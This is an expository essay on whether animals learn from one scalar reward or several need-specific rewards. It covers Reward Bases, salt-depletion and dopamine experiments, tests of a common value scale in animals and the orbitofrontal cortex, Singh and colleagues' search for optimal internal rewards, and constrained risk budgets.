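The current needs supply the weights mᵢ when the animal chooses:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

For option B, the animal stores a value of 1 for food and 2 for water. The weighted total is 1.4 when the animal is hungry and becomes 2.2 as soon as it is thirsty. As with the two learners at the fork in the path, the animal's choices can reveal its separate values only when the weights change.

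To fit the salt-lever experiment, Millidge and colleagues assume that rats are born with a salt component, which records how much salt to expect after each cue. Its weight is negative when the body has enough sodium and positive when it has too little. The simulated animal then approaches the salt lever at once, while the ordinary learner keeps avoiding it. The fit mostly shows that the mechanism works, since the researchers chose the change in weight to match the rats' change in behavior.

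The two models make different predictions about which strength of salt solution a depleted animal will prefer. Suppose the learned values of cues for weak, medium and strong salt are −1, −2 and −3. If depletion changes a weight of −1 to +1, as in Reward Bases, the values become 1, 2 and 3, and strong salt becomes the best. If depletion adds 4 to every value, as in the additive version of Zhang and colleagues' formula, the values become 3, 2 and 1, and weak salt stays the best. Zhang and colleagues chose addition partly because they considered a reversed order unrealistic. Testing newly depleted rats with all three cues, before they taste any salt, would show which prediction is right.

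Millidge and colleagues also modeled an experiment in which rats earned food from one lever and sucrose from another. After the rats had eaten their fill of one reward, its lever triggered less dopamine release than the other lever on the first trial, before the rats had received that reward again. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues likewise found that satiety quickly reduced the dopamine response to a food cue without the cue being paired with food again.

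To match the dopamine data, Millidge and colleagues had to multiply each error by the weight of the current need. In this version the weight enters the update twice, so the speed of learning depends on its square. A hungry animal with a water weight of 0.2 would learn about water at 4 percent of its speed at a weight of 1. This agrees with findings that animals learn less about a reward when they don't need it. Fish that first met a stimulus while hungry, for example, later preferred it to an equally palatable one they had met while full. But it also means that an animal may have learned little about water by the time it becomes thirsty.

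The most direct evidence for separate errors comes from recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, which Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed. The monkey saw images that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. All 19 neurons responded more when the image predicted something the monkey valued more, but in 7 the response also depended on whether it was juice or banana. Neurons that responded strongly to the image for the most juice were no more likely than others to respond strongly to the image for the most banana. If the neurons shared one error, strong responses to the two images should have gone together, because these were the monkey's two favorite rewards.

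Most of the neurons carried a mixture of the two errors, so Millidge and colleagues built a network that can still learn the right values from mixed signals. Banana and juice differ more in the needs they serve than two flavors of the same drink do, so this result is better evidence for separate rewards than a response to a change of flavor. However, the data come from one monkey, and no one tested whether the errors for juice and banana train different values.

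A vector reward does not remove the weakness of weighted sums. Reward Bases adds its components with weights fixed at the moment of choice, so an animal using it would still pass over the foraging site that offers some food and some water.

### Do shifting exchange rates rule out a single objective?

Vamplew and colleagues argue that no single-objective account of the brain works well because the brain keeps changing how much it values one need relative to another. Their argument rules out a reward that gives food and water fixed weights, but the drive formula in homeostatic reinforcement learning changes these relative values by itself.

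With exponents of 4 and 2, an animal that lacks 3 units of food and 1 of water gets about 90 times as much reward from a unit of food as from a unit of water. If it lacks 6 units of water instead of 1, a unit of food brings about a twelfth as much reward as a unit of water. The reward is a single number in both cases, but the value of food relative to water falls by a factor of about a thousand.

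Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about learning. They write that an agent that has observed only its current reward has no basis for adapting when that reward changes significantly. A learner with a vector reward can keep learning about every component, even those that matter little at the time, and can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change. The salt-lever rats adapted that quickly. Whether this is evidence that they used a vector depends on how well a learner with a scalar reward can do with more information.

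### Two ways to adapt with a scalar reward

A learner could take its internal state as an input, as Yoshida and colleagues recommend for homeostatic agents. It would then store the values 3.0 and 1.4 for when it is hungry, and 0.6 and 2.2 for when it is thirsty. After training in both states, it could switch between the two pairs instantly, so a quick switch between ordinary hunger and ordinary thirst is no evidence of a stored vector.

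Millidge and colleagues object that a learner has much more to learn if it treats hunger and thirst as part of its state. In a room of 36 squares, with ten levels each of hunger and thirst, it would need 3,600 values, compared with 72 if it learned food and water values separately. It may also fail in a bodily state it has never experienced, which is why the salt-lever experiment is a harder test than a switch from hunger to thirst.

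It could still pass by extrapolating. Suppose a rat's sodium varied a little during training, and salt was worth −3 at a surplus of 3, −2 at a surplus of 2 and −1 at a surplus of 1. A straight line through these values gives +2 at a deficit of 2. An experimenter could rule this out only by holding the rats' sodium steady during training.

Planning is the stronger reply. A planner stores which events follow which, such as a salty taste after the lever, and computes their value when it needs it. With a single reward function that takes current needs as inputs, it can work out that salt is now good. The reward remains scalar, and the behavior is the same as that of an agent that stores a vector. Robinson and Berridge's own explanation, that the rat remembers the sensation and values it afresh, is a form of planning. But the planner must evaluate an imagined taste in a state where it has never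 had that taste, and the incentive-learning experiments suggest that rats can't always do so.

Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may plan in these tasks, but doubt that planning explains everything. They point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behavior to their needs and have different dopamine neurons for sugar and water. This weakens the case for elaborate planning, though a fly that switches between familiar states could be using its internal state as an input.

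An experimenter could distinguish planning from stored vectors by changing what lies at the end of a route. Suppose a rat learns that a tunnel leads to a chamber with salt. The experimenter then replaces the salt with water and places the rat directly in the chamber. Later, the experimenter depletes the rat's sodium and puts it at the tunnel entrance. A rat with a stored salt value for the tunnel should go in, because it has not been through the tunnel since the change, while a rat that plans should know the salt is gone.

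| What the learner stores | Switch between familiar hunger and thirst | First time short of salt | Salt gone from the end of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per option | Must relearn | Must relearn | Must relearn |
| One value per option for each internal state | Adapts at once | Must relearn, unless it extrapolates | Must relearn |
| A separate value for each need | Adapts at once | Adapts at once | Must relearn |
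| What follows what | Adapts at once | Adapts at once, if it can value an imagined outcome | Adapts at once |

Another test would be to revalue one of two foods that serve the same need. If an animal has a single value for energy, feeding it one food until it is full should weaken the pull of both foods' cues equally. A planner that remembers each food's taste can weaken the pull of one food's cues without changing the other's. The rats with food and sucrose levers come close to this test, because both rewards supply calories, yet the dopamine response fell more for the one they had eaten. Millidge and colleagues reproduced the result by giving food and sucrose separate components. If every food that an animal can tell apart needs its own component, the components no longer correspond to needs, and the stored vector begins to look like a memory of which food follows which cue.

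## Whether animals compare different goods on a common scale

An animal that remembers separately where it found food and where it found water still has to choose between them. It may do this by valuing each option on a common scale and taking the one with the higher value. A stable common scale rules out certain patterns of choice, so experimenters can test for such a scale by observing choices before they examine the brain.

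### What a stable scale rules out

Suppose berries are worth 5 to a bird, seeds 3 and insects 2. The bird's preferences should be transitive, so if it prefers berries to seeds and seeds to insects, it should also prefer berries to insects. Adding insects to the menu should also not change how it ranks berries against seeds, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because an animal's choices vary from trial to trial, researchers often state this property as a constant ratio between how often the animal chooses each of the two original options. If the bird takes berries on 60 percent of trials and seeds on 40 percent, and then takes insects on 10 percent once they are added, it should take berries on 54 percent and seeds on 36 percent. A weaker requirement, regularity, is that adding insects should never make the bird take berries more often.

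An animal without a common scale can break these rules, for example if it compares sites one attribute at a time and goes to the site that is better on most attributes.

| | Food | Water | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Site B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Site C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose an animal compares options two at a time and chooses the one that is better on at least two of food, water and safety. It prefers A to B because A has more food and water, B to C because B has more food and is safer, and C to A because C has more water and is safer. Walasek and Brown argue that people have no universal scale of value and must rely on ranks, which makes inconsistent choices like these unavoidable (*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, 2023).

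Consistent choices are weaker evidence for a common scale than inconsistent choices are against it, because an animal that follows fixed priorities also chooses consistently. To test for a common scale, an experimenter has to vary the amounts of each good and see whether enough of one makes up for a shortage of another.

### Animals that pass the tests

*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes an experiment in which male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, two strains at a time, as if they ranked all ten in one order. The paper adds that choices between single items can't show whether an animal trades amounts of one good against another. In the worm experiments, the foods varied in amount as well as quality, and the worms chose as if they were maximizing utility, the economist's term for value on a single scale. *C. elegans* has only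 about 300 neurons, so an animal can behave this way without a cortex.

In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, two monkeys chose between bundles that contained different amounts of the same two liquids. If a monkey is indifferent between 4 drops of each liquid, 6 drops of the first with 3 of the second, and 10 of the first with 2 of the second, a line through these three points is an indifference curve, and every bundle on it has the same value to the monkey. A monkey that gave the first liquid absolute priority would have no such curves, because no amount of the second could make up for losing a drop of the first. Activity in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just behind the eyes, was similar for bundles on the same curve and differed between bundles on different curves.

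Monkeys also come close to meeting two of the formal conditions for a scalar reward, continuity and independence. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that when monkeys rank one option between two others, they treat it as equal in value to some gamble between those two. Independence holds less well. Across thousands of choices between gambles, the three monkeys in *Risky choice* seldom reversed a preference when the experimenters changed both gambles in the same way, but the strength of their preferences often changed. The best explanation was that the monkeys overweighted or underweighted some probabilities.

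Most of these experiments compare goods that serve similar needs. A monkey could rank two sweet drinks by sugar content, and a worm could rank two kinds of bacteria by how well they nourish it, without either having a scale that also covers water, warmth and safety. Walasek and Brown make this point about people, arguing that a university can compare two candidates as researchers or as teachers but has no scale for weighing research against teaching.

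### Animals that fail them

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, varied how much food an option offered and how far the animal had to go into a tube to get it. In both species, adding a third option changed the relative preference between the original two. Suppose one feeder has three pieces of food 50 centimeters into a tube, and another has one piece at 10 centimeters. A third feeder, with two pieces at 60 centimeters, is worse than the first in both respects. If a bird assigns each feeder a fixed value, adding the third should not affect its preference between the other two. A bird that judges feeders against one another may like the first more, because it is clearly better than the third. Bateson and colleagues (2002) add that gray jays and honeybees have also made intransitive choices between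 options that differed in two attributes.

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that a third odor reversed worms' preference between two others. Given two odors and a neutral liquid, about twice as many worms went to the first odor as to the second. When a third odor replaced the neutral liquid, about twice as many went to the second odor as to the first, although only about 10 percent chose the third. The researchers traced this reversal to interactions within single sensory neurons. The third odor changed how the worms sensed the other two, so the inconsistency arose before the worms could have compared any values.

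Other failures are milder. Bateson (2002) let starlings choose among three options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. The birds' choices satisfied transitivity and regularity, but they preferred their favorite to their second choice more strongly when the third option was present. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, some monkeys had circular food preferences when they were full, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hunger made their choices more consistent, perhaps because a full monkey values all the foods about equally. The paper's example monkey was offered each pair only twice in each condition, so a few cycles could arise by chance.

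### Why a sensible animal might look inconsistent

Experimenters can describe the options to people, but an animal has to learn about them by using them, which can change its internal state. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that such changes can explain some apparent irrationality. A starling that spends part of its training at a poor third feeder may eat less and start the test hungrier. Its hunger could then change its preference between the other two feeders, even if it values both on a single scale that depends on hunger.

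Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an animal can choose intransitively even when it is maximizing its reproductive fitness. This can happen because an option that the animal doesn't choose now may insure it against a run of bad luck later. Suppose a bird forages at the same two patches every day of a long season, and each patch affects its fitness as follows:

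| Patch | If the bird is well fed | If the bird is starving |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gains 3, but is starving the next day half the time | Dies |
| B | Gains 1 and stays well fed | Gains nothing, but recovers |
| C | Gains 0.9 and stays well fed | Dies |

If A and B are available, the bird should visit A when well fed and B when starving. It then gains an average of 2 a day, compared with 1 if it always visits B. If B and C are available, it should visit B. If A and C are available, neither patch can save a starving bird, so each visit to A carries a 50% chance of death. A well-fed bird with most of the season ahead should therefore visit C. So the same well-fed bird prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and each choice maximizes its expected fitness.

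Each patch in this example has a value on a single scale, but the value of A depends on whether B is nearby. Intransitive choice therefore rules out a fixed value for each patch but not a common scale. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston found that natural selection can also favor inconsistent choices when foods take different amounts of time to handle. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares these choices to those of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer may prefer house B to house A if only those two are for sale, but prefer A if house C is also for sale.

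These arguments show what could happen, but they do not establish that the jays or honeybees had such reasons. If observers can always add another feature to the animal's state, they can reconcile any choice with a common scale, and the claim that one exists becomes untestable. In a fair test, experimenters would feed the animals equally beforehand and teach them that the options offered today do not predict what will be available tomorrow.

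The scale on which monkeys value rewards can change over time, even in well-trained animals. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, inferred utility curves from monkeys' choices and found that the curves stretched and shifted over several months as the mean and range of the rewards changed. The adjustment was usually incomplete, so the curves also reflected rewards the monkeys had received weeks earlier.

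### Neurons that follow the value of juice

*Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) provides the best-known evidence for a common scale in the brain. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts, and the researchers inferred the juices' relative value from these choices. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and is indifferent between three drops of apple and one of grape. One drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple, and every offer can be expressed in drops of apple.

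Because the choices are noisy, the laboratory estimates this exchange rate by fitting a curve. If a monkey can have q_A drops of juice A or q_B drops of juice B, then, apart from any effect of the order of the offers,

probability of choosing B = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A))

Φ converts a score into a probability, and a score of 0 gives 50 percent. The coefficient a₁ measures how consistently the monkey chooses. The exchange rate is exp(−a₀/a₁), so with a₀ = −4.4 and a₁ = 4, one drop of A is worth exp(1.1) ≈ 3 drops of B.

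Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of neurons. A monkey might, for example, turn down one drop of grape juice for four drops of apple juice.

- An offer value cell for grape follows the value of the grape juice on offer, which is 3.
- A chosen value cell follows the value of whatever the monkey takes, which is 4.
- A chosen juice cell signals that the monkey took apple.

So the orbitofrontal cortex has signals for both the inputs to the decision and its outcome. In a second paper, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that the signals for a good's value did not depend on which other good was offered, as a stable scale requires. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the finding with a restaurant menu, where the neurons respond to steak in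 the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster.

A correlation cannot show that monkeys use these signals to choose, so the laboratory changed the signals with electric current. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), low currents raised the value of individual offers and biased the monkeys' choices predictably, while high currents made their choices more erratic. But a high current can spread to nearby nerve fibers and affect other regions.

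Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamperes. Two monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, so they could compare them only once the second had appeared. Stimulation during the second offer (42 sessions) made their choices less consistent but left the exchange rate between the juices unchanged. Stimulation during the first offer (49 sessions) did not make their choices less consistent. If stimulation halved a₁ from 4 to 2 while the exchange rate stayed at 3, for example, the monkey would take four drops of B over one of A on 72 percent of trials instead of 87, and two drops of B over one of A on 21 percent instead of 5.

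The monkeys responded as quickly as before, made no more errors, and did not resort to repeating their last choice or favoring one side. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disturbed the comparison but not the values themselves. This is good evidence that the region helps monkeys choose between juices. It is weaker evidence about whether they compare them on a common scale, because choices could also become more erratic if the current disturbed a comparison of sweetness and amount, one attribute at a time.

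### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain computes values by default. By value they mean a single abstract number for how much an option is worth, on a scale common to all goods. They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value, but argue that these neurons may signal something else.

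Valuable things attract attention and prompt more vigorous movement, so a neuron's firing may correlate with value because it reflects one of these instead. A neuron may also identify an option without encoding its value. Suppose some neurons only distinguish three juices, and each responds to them with random strengths. The three responses can fall in six possible orders, and two of these follow value, either rising or falling, so a third of the neurons would appear to track value. This objection is weaker when there are more offers, since with five offers only two of the 120 possible orders follow value.

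Hayden and Niv point out that many orbitofrontal responses to an option depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option when it was paired with a better one and strongly when it was paired with a worse one. Such a signal shows which option the animal prefers, but does not give the option a value that holds across different sets of options. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses, but say most studies have found that responses depend on the alternatives.

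Researchers infer value from choice, so anything that affects choice will correlate with value. Even the 2020 stimulation result is ambiguous, because a current that raised a monkey's tendency to pick a juice would look the same as one that raised the juice's value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge no one had run. If neurons encode value, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.05-milliliter offers of juice much as they respond to a single 0.10-milliliter offer.

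People and animals can choose in several ways without assigning each option an overall value. Someone looking for an apartment can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar. When a swarm of honeybees picks a new home, the sites differ in about 20 respects, but each scout assesses only three or four of them, and does so poorly. Scouts then recruit others to the sites they like until one site wins, so the swarm can usually choose without any bee knowing a site's total value.

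Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that the brain learns directly what to do. In an actor-critic, a type of reinforcement learner, the critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation and computes prediction errors. The actor strengthens an action after a positive error and weakens it after a negative one. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then chooses as well as possible, but its strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

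An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) supports this account for people. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. The worse option in the first pair might gain 0.25 on average, while the better option in the second pair might lose 0.25. When participants later chose between these two, they tended to pick the one that lost on average. People who had learned only to avoid the first option and pick the second would choose this way, but people who had learned the options' values would not.

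Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, published in the same journal issue, propose that the orbitofrontal cortex constructs value from features such as sweetness and amount, rather than encoding it. They agree that encoding makes little sense, because value isn't a feature of the outside world, and if a region received a value from elsewhere, another region would already have computed it. In their model, one layer of neurons represents the features, and a second combines them into a value that other regions can use. They think this value must be a position on a scale, because people can rate how much they like a single item without comparing it to anything.

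The model explains why brain scans of people show activity rising with value overall, although the activity of single neurons in monkeys is as likely to fall with value as to rise. In simulations that matched the scans, between 49.8 and 65.6 percent of neurons became more active as value rose, compared with 53.8 percent in a set of monkey recordings. This fit doesn't favor the model over Hayden and Niv's account, because neurons that only identified the options would also split about evenly. Stronger evidence for the model is that simulated damage to an extended version of it produced systematically intransitive choices, as orbitofrontal damage does in patients. It is less clear why damage would have this effect if the region only kept track of which option was which.

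### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

If animals need value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex to choose, silencing the region should disrupt their choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested this in six rats that chose between different numbers of flavored food pellets, and found that silencing the medial part of the region had no effect on choice. The rats had stable exchange rates between flavors, from 1:1 to more than 8:1, and these rates were consistent across pairs of flavors, as expected if the rats valued the foods on a common scale.

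The researchers then silenced the inner part of the region with light while the rats were choosing. The average exchange rate was 1.649 with the laser off and 1.650 with it on, and the rats chose just as consistently. Silencing the same area did affect how the rats worked for food when each reward required more effort than the last, so the method was effective. In an earlier experiment, the team had silenced the outer part, also without changing the rats' choices. The researchers suggest that several overlapping circuits support this kind of choice.

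Miller, Botvinick and Brody, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated choosing from learning. A rat first picked one of two ports, then went to a second port that sometimes delivered a reward. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex while the rat was choosing had no effect, but silencing it around the time of the outcome impaired what the rat learned from that outcome. Neurons in this region also carried more information about the value of the port the rat was learning about than about the values of the ports it was choosing between.

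A reviewer objected that the two signals differed only modestly, since one accounted for 1.1 percent of the variation in neural activity and the other for 0.52 percent. Another suggested that the task might favor the result, because rats could choose by habit but needed the orbitofrontal cortex for the kind of learning the experimenters measured. Miller and colleagues softened their claim that the region is not necessary for choice.

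*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite result, also in rats, which chose between different amounts of blackcurrant- and lemon-flavored water. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in 12 rats, they were less likely to take the larger reward, and their usual preference for one flavor broke down. Silencing part of the striatum, or only the fibers running to it from the orbitofrontal cortex, also made the rats worse at picking the larger reward but left their flavor preferences intact. When only one option was available, rats with either region silenced still responded faster to cues for larger rewards, so they had not forgotten what the cues meant.

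Gore and colleagues conclude that the path to the striatum matters for decisions about amount but not for flavor preferences. But a noisier comparison of combined values would produce the same result, because choices would become less consistent without shifting the point of indifference, as in the stimulated monkeys. Gore and colleagues' recordings fit less well with a common scale. Most orbitofrontal activity reflected the size of the reward on the left or right and the side the rat chose, whereas Ballesta and colleagues say that monkey orbitofrontal cortex has no spatial signals.

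Mice fit neither pattern exactly. Ballesta and colleagues report that when researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, the animals still chose, but they repeated their last choice or kept licking on one side. An animal may therefore use values when it can and simpler rules otherwise. If so, a rat that has practiced the same choices for months might not need orbitofrontal values, while a less practiced animal might. That could explain some of the conflict, although the experiments also differ in species, method and the part of the region silenced.

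Stott and Redish (2015) note in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that researchers have found signals related to value in many brain regions, including some that process vision and movement. If these signals can conflict, the brain needs a way to resolve the conflict, and an animal's exchange rates between goods might depend on which system is in control.

*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether the orbitofrontal cortex represents the values of options or the animal's current situation, such as which rule applies. Monkeys with damage to the central part of the region can learn which objects go with which foods, but they keep choosing the object for their favorite food even after eating their fill of it. Both theories can accommodate this difficulty with revaluation, since the second allows value to be part of a situation. Barack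 also reports evidence against each theory. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage can learn new rewards normally and keep track of hidden strategies.

### Choosing on one scale and learning from one number

According to Barack, Padoa-Schioppa has answered some of the contrary evidence by separating the values that animals use to choose from the values in theories of learning. Padoa-Schioppa writes that, in principle, the two "have nothing to do with one another." His monkeys know the juices well and have nothing left to learn when they choose. But if he is right, his results support only the claim that animals compare goods on a common scale, not the claim that one number trains the animal's learning system.

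Choosing on a common scale doesn't require learning from a single reward, or vice versa. An animal with separate learners for food and water can still choose between them on one scale, as at the fork in the path. An actor-critic learns from a single reward but stores no values for its options. If it learns about different options on separate occasions, as Palminteri's participants did, its later choices between them may be inconsistent. A jay that chooses inconsistently could therefore still have learned from a single reward.

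A scalar reward requires a common scale at some stage, as Hayden and Niv acknowledge, because a learner can't add food and water into one total without an exchange rate between them. The learner needs that rate to compute the reward when the outcome arrives, but may not need it again when it chooses.

Exchange rates measured from choices would still help test the training claim. If one number trains the animal, an animal that expects food but gets water it values equally should show no prediction error. The experimenter needs the exchange rate to know how much water to give. With the wrong amount, a response to the swap could simply reflect the animal's preference for one outcome over the other.

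## Evolutionary fitness and lethal limits as arguments about a single objective

Natural selection could have set the exchange rate between food and water that homeostatic reinforcement learning assumes. Each drive presumably exists because it helped an animal's ancestors reproduce, and selection would have strengthened or weakened it according to how much it helped. A defender of scalar reward can therefore grant that animals have many drives but argue that all of them serve one objective, reproductive success. Vamplew and colleagues accept part of this argument, that evolution optimizes fitness.

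### Valuing every action in future offspring

The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued for such a measure in 1986. In a passage that Spurrett quotes, they argue that anyone who explains behavior by its evolutionary advantage needs a "common currency" for the benefits and drawbacks of different actions. They value each action by its effect on the animal's expected number of future offspring.

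Suppose a small bird has an hour of daylight left in winter. If it lives until spring, it will raise 4 young on average. It can feed in the open, hide, or sing for a mate, which adds 0.3 young on average. Feeding and singing each carry a 5 percent risk from predators. A bird that feeds and escapes the predators will survive the night, while a bird that hasn't fed has a 30 percent chance of starving if it is thin and a 2 percent chance if it is fat. The expected numbers of young are:

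| | Thin bird | Fat bird |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Hide | 2.80 | 3.92 |
| Sing | 2.96 | 4.02 |

A bird should feed when it is thin and sing when it is fat. Food, danger and mating have no common unit of their own, but a biologist can compare them by how each changes the bird's expected number of offspring. Death needs no special rule in this comparison, because a dead bird has no future offspring.

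A bird that feeds when thin and sings when fat gets the same result as the biologist's calculation without representing any of these numbers. The example therefore supports the selection claim and the description claim, but it doesn't show what trains the bird.

### Searching for the best internal reward

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes fitness from reward and treats finding a good reward function as a search problem. (Satinder Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*.) A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, while a reward function gives the learner one number at each step. The optimal reward function is the one that leads a particular learner to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

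In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between environments. Each meal added one to the agent's fitness, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

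The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward function received slightly less reward when it was also thirsty, even though the fitness function did not include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way. Results depended heavily on the size of the penalty and were best at 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents drank so much that they ate too little.

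In the second experiment, food came in boxes, and an agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no agent could gain fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less just after it opened a box (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes, which an observer might have called play, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents trained on fitness alone still had to learn to open boxes at that point.

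An agent can do better with a reward other than fitness when its learning time or foresight is limited. Singh and colleagues used a learning algorithm that, with enough experience, finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn that drinking leads to eating, but its life is short, and the thirst penalty helps it learn this sooner. Similarly, if an animal can plan only two steps ahead and food is five steps away, a reward for eating gives it no reason to go in any particular direction, whereas a reward for following the smell of food does. Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalize this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* to a design principle, in which the designer chooses the agent's internal rewards to serve the designer's own goals.

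The best reward can also depend on details of the learner, such as its initial value estimates. The simplest fitness-based reward, which gave a positive number for a meal and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because it had no negative numbers. Their agents started with value estimates close to zero, so a small penalty for the usual situation made untried actions look better and led the agents to explore.

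These experiments separate the designer's objective from the agent's, as Bowling and colleagues do in their theorem. When the designer and agent are distinct, the conditions for a scalar reward apply to the designer's preferences over histories, and those histories may include things the agent never observes. If we treat selection as the designer, it depends on how many grandchildren an animal leaves, but the animal has to learn from what its body can detect now, such as sweetness or cold.

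### Animals that do not aim to reproduce

Vamplew and colleagues reply similarly to the evolutionary argument, pointing out that animals pursue food, company and sex without having to represent reproduction as a goal. They add that internal rewards are useful because they arrive sooner. An animal gets feedback as soon as it tastes a nutrient, while the benefit to its health may take weeks. They also cite work in which artificial agents learned better after researchers split one reward into several correlated with it.

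This is a good answer to anyone who infers from natural selection that fitness is the animal's reward, but it doesn't show that the animal has several rewards. The agents in the grid had no representation of fitness either, yet they learned from one number that combined hunger and thirst. However, Singh and colleagues searched only among scalar rewards, so their results can't show that a scalar is better than separate rewards for food and water.

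Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even if "survival" describes what a squirrel maximizes, that description doesn't explain how the squirrel's reward works or help an engineer design a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

### A risk budget that no fixed reward can express

Hamidi and Deacon grant that a drive function can combine many drives into one scalar, and that weights which change with context can become part of the state. Their objection to a single objective is based on lethal limits. An animal dies if its temperature or salt level gets too high or too low, so they think a drive works more like a criterion to meet than a quantity to maximize. Their example is a forager that gathers food while keeping its risk below a set limit. Computer scientists call this a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the average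 of another above a threshold.

This objection relies on two of the five conditions that Bowling and colleagues set for a scalar reward. The first is independence, which means that mixing the same third prospect into two others never changes which one the agent prefers. The second is continuity, which means that some gamble on the best and worst of three prospects is exactly as good as the middle one.

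A risk budget violates the independence axiom. An example is a forager that wants as much food as possible but will not accept an average risk of death above 2 percent a day.

| Plan | Average food | Average risk | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 4% | No |
| Forest edge | 6 | 2% | Yes |
| Coin toss between field and burrow | 5 | 2% | Yes |
| Coin toss between edge and burrow | 3 | 1% | Yes |

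The forager prefers the edge to the field, but it prefers the field if a coin toss gives it an even chance of staying in the burrow whichever it chooses.

Continuity fails too. The forager ranks the edge above the burrow, and the burrow above the field. Any gamble on the edge and the field exceeds the budget as soon as the field has some chance, so it is worse than the burrow, but the edge on its own is better. No gamble on the two is exactly as good as the burrow. (The example that Bowling and colleagues give for continuity contains a slip, because it treats as over the limit an outcome that their own table allows.)

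If the field and the burrow were the only options, the best plan would be to toss a coin every day. A scalar reward can't score the coin toss above both the field and the burrow. If the reward subtracts 2 units of food for each percentage point of risk, the field scores 2 and the burrow 0, so the forager always goes to the field. At 3 units it always stays in the burrow. At exactly 2.5 units all three plans score 0, so the reward gives the forager no reason to choose the coin toss. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that this is a general problem with finding the right penalty and including it in the reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a wider class of goals, which includes constrained ones, can't be expressed as a fixed reward for states and actions.

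A reward that changes during training can do better than a fixed one. The blog post describes a method that raises the penalty while the agent is over its budget and lowers it while the agent is under. The agent still receives one number at each moment. Hamidi and Deacon are right that no fixed scalar reward represents the forager's goal, but a changing scalar reward could still train a forager to pursue it.

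### Death does not set an average

The weaker step in the argument is the move from lethal limits to average budgets. A lethal limit applies within one life. An animal whose body temperature is 45°C for half the day and 29°C for the other half will die, even though its average is a healthy 37°C. The risk of death is an average over the lives an animal might lead, but a lethal limit doesn't cap that risk, since it only determines which animals die.

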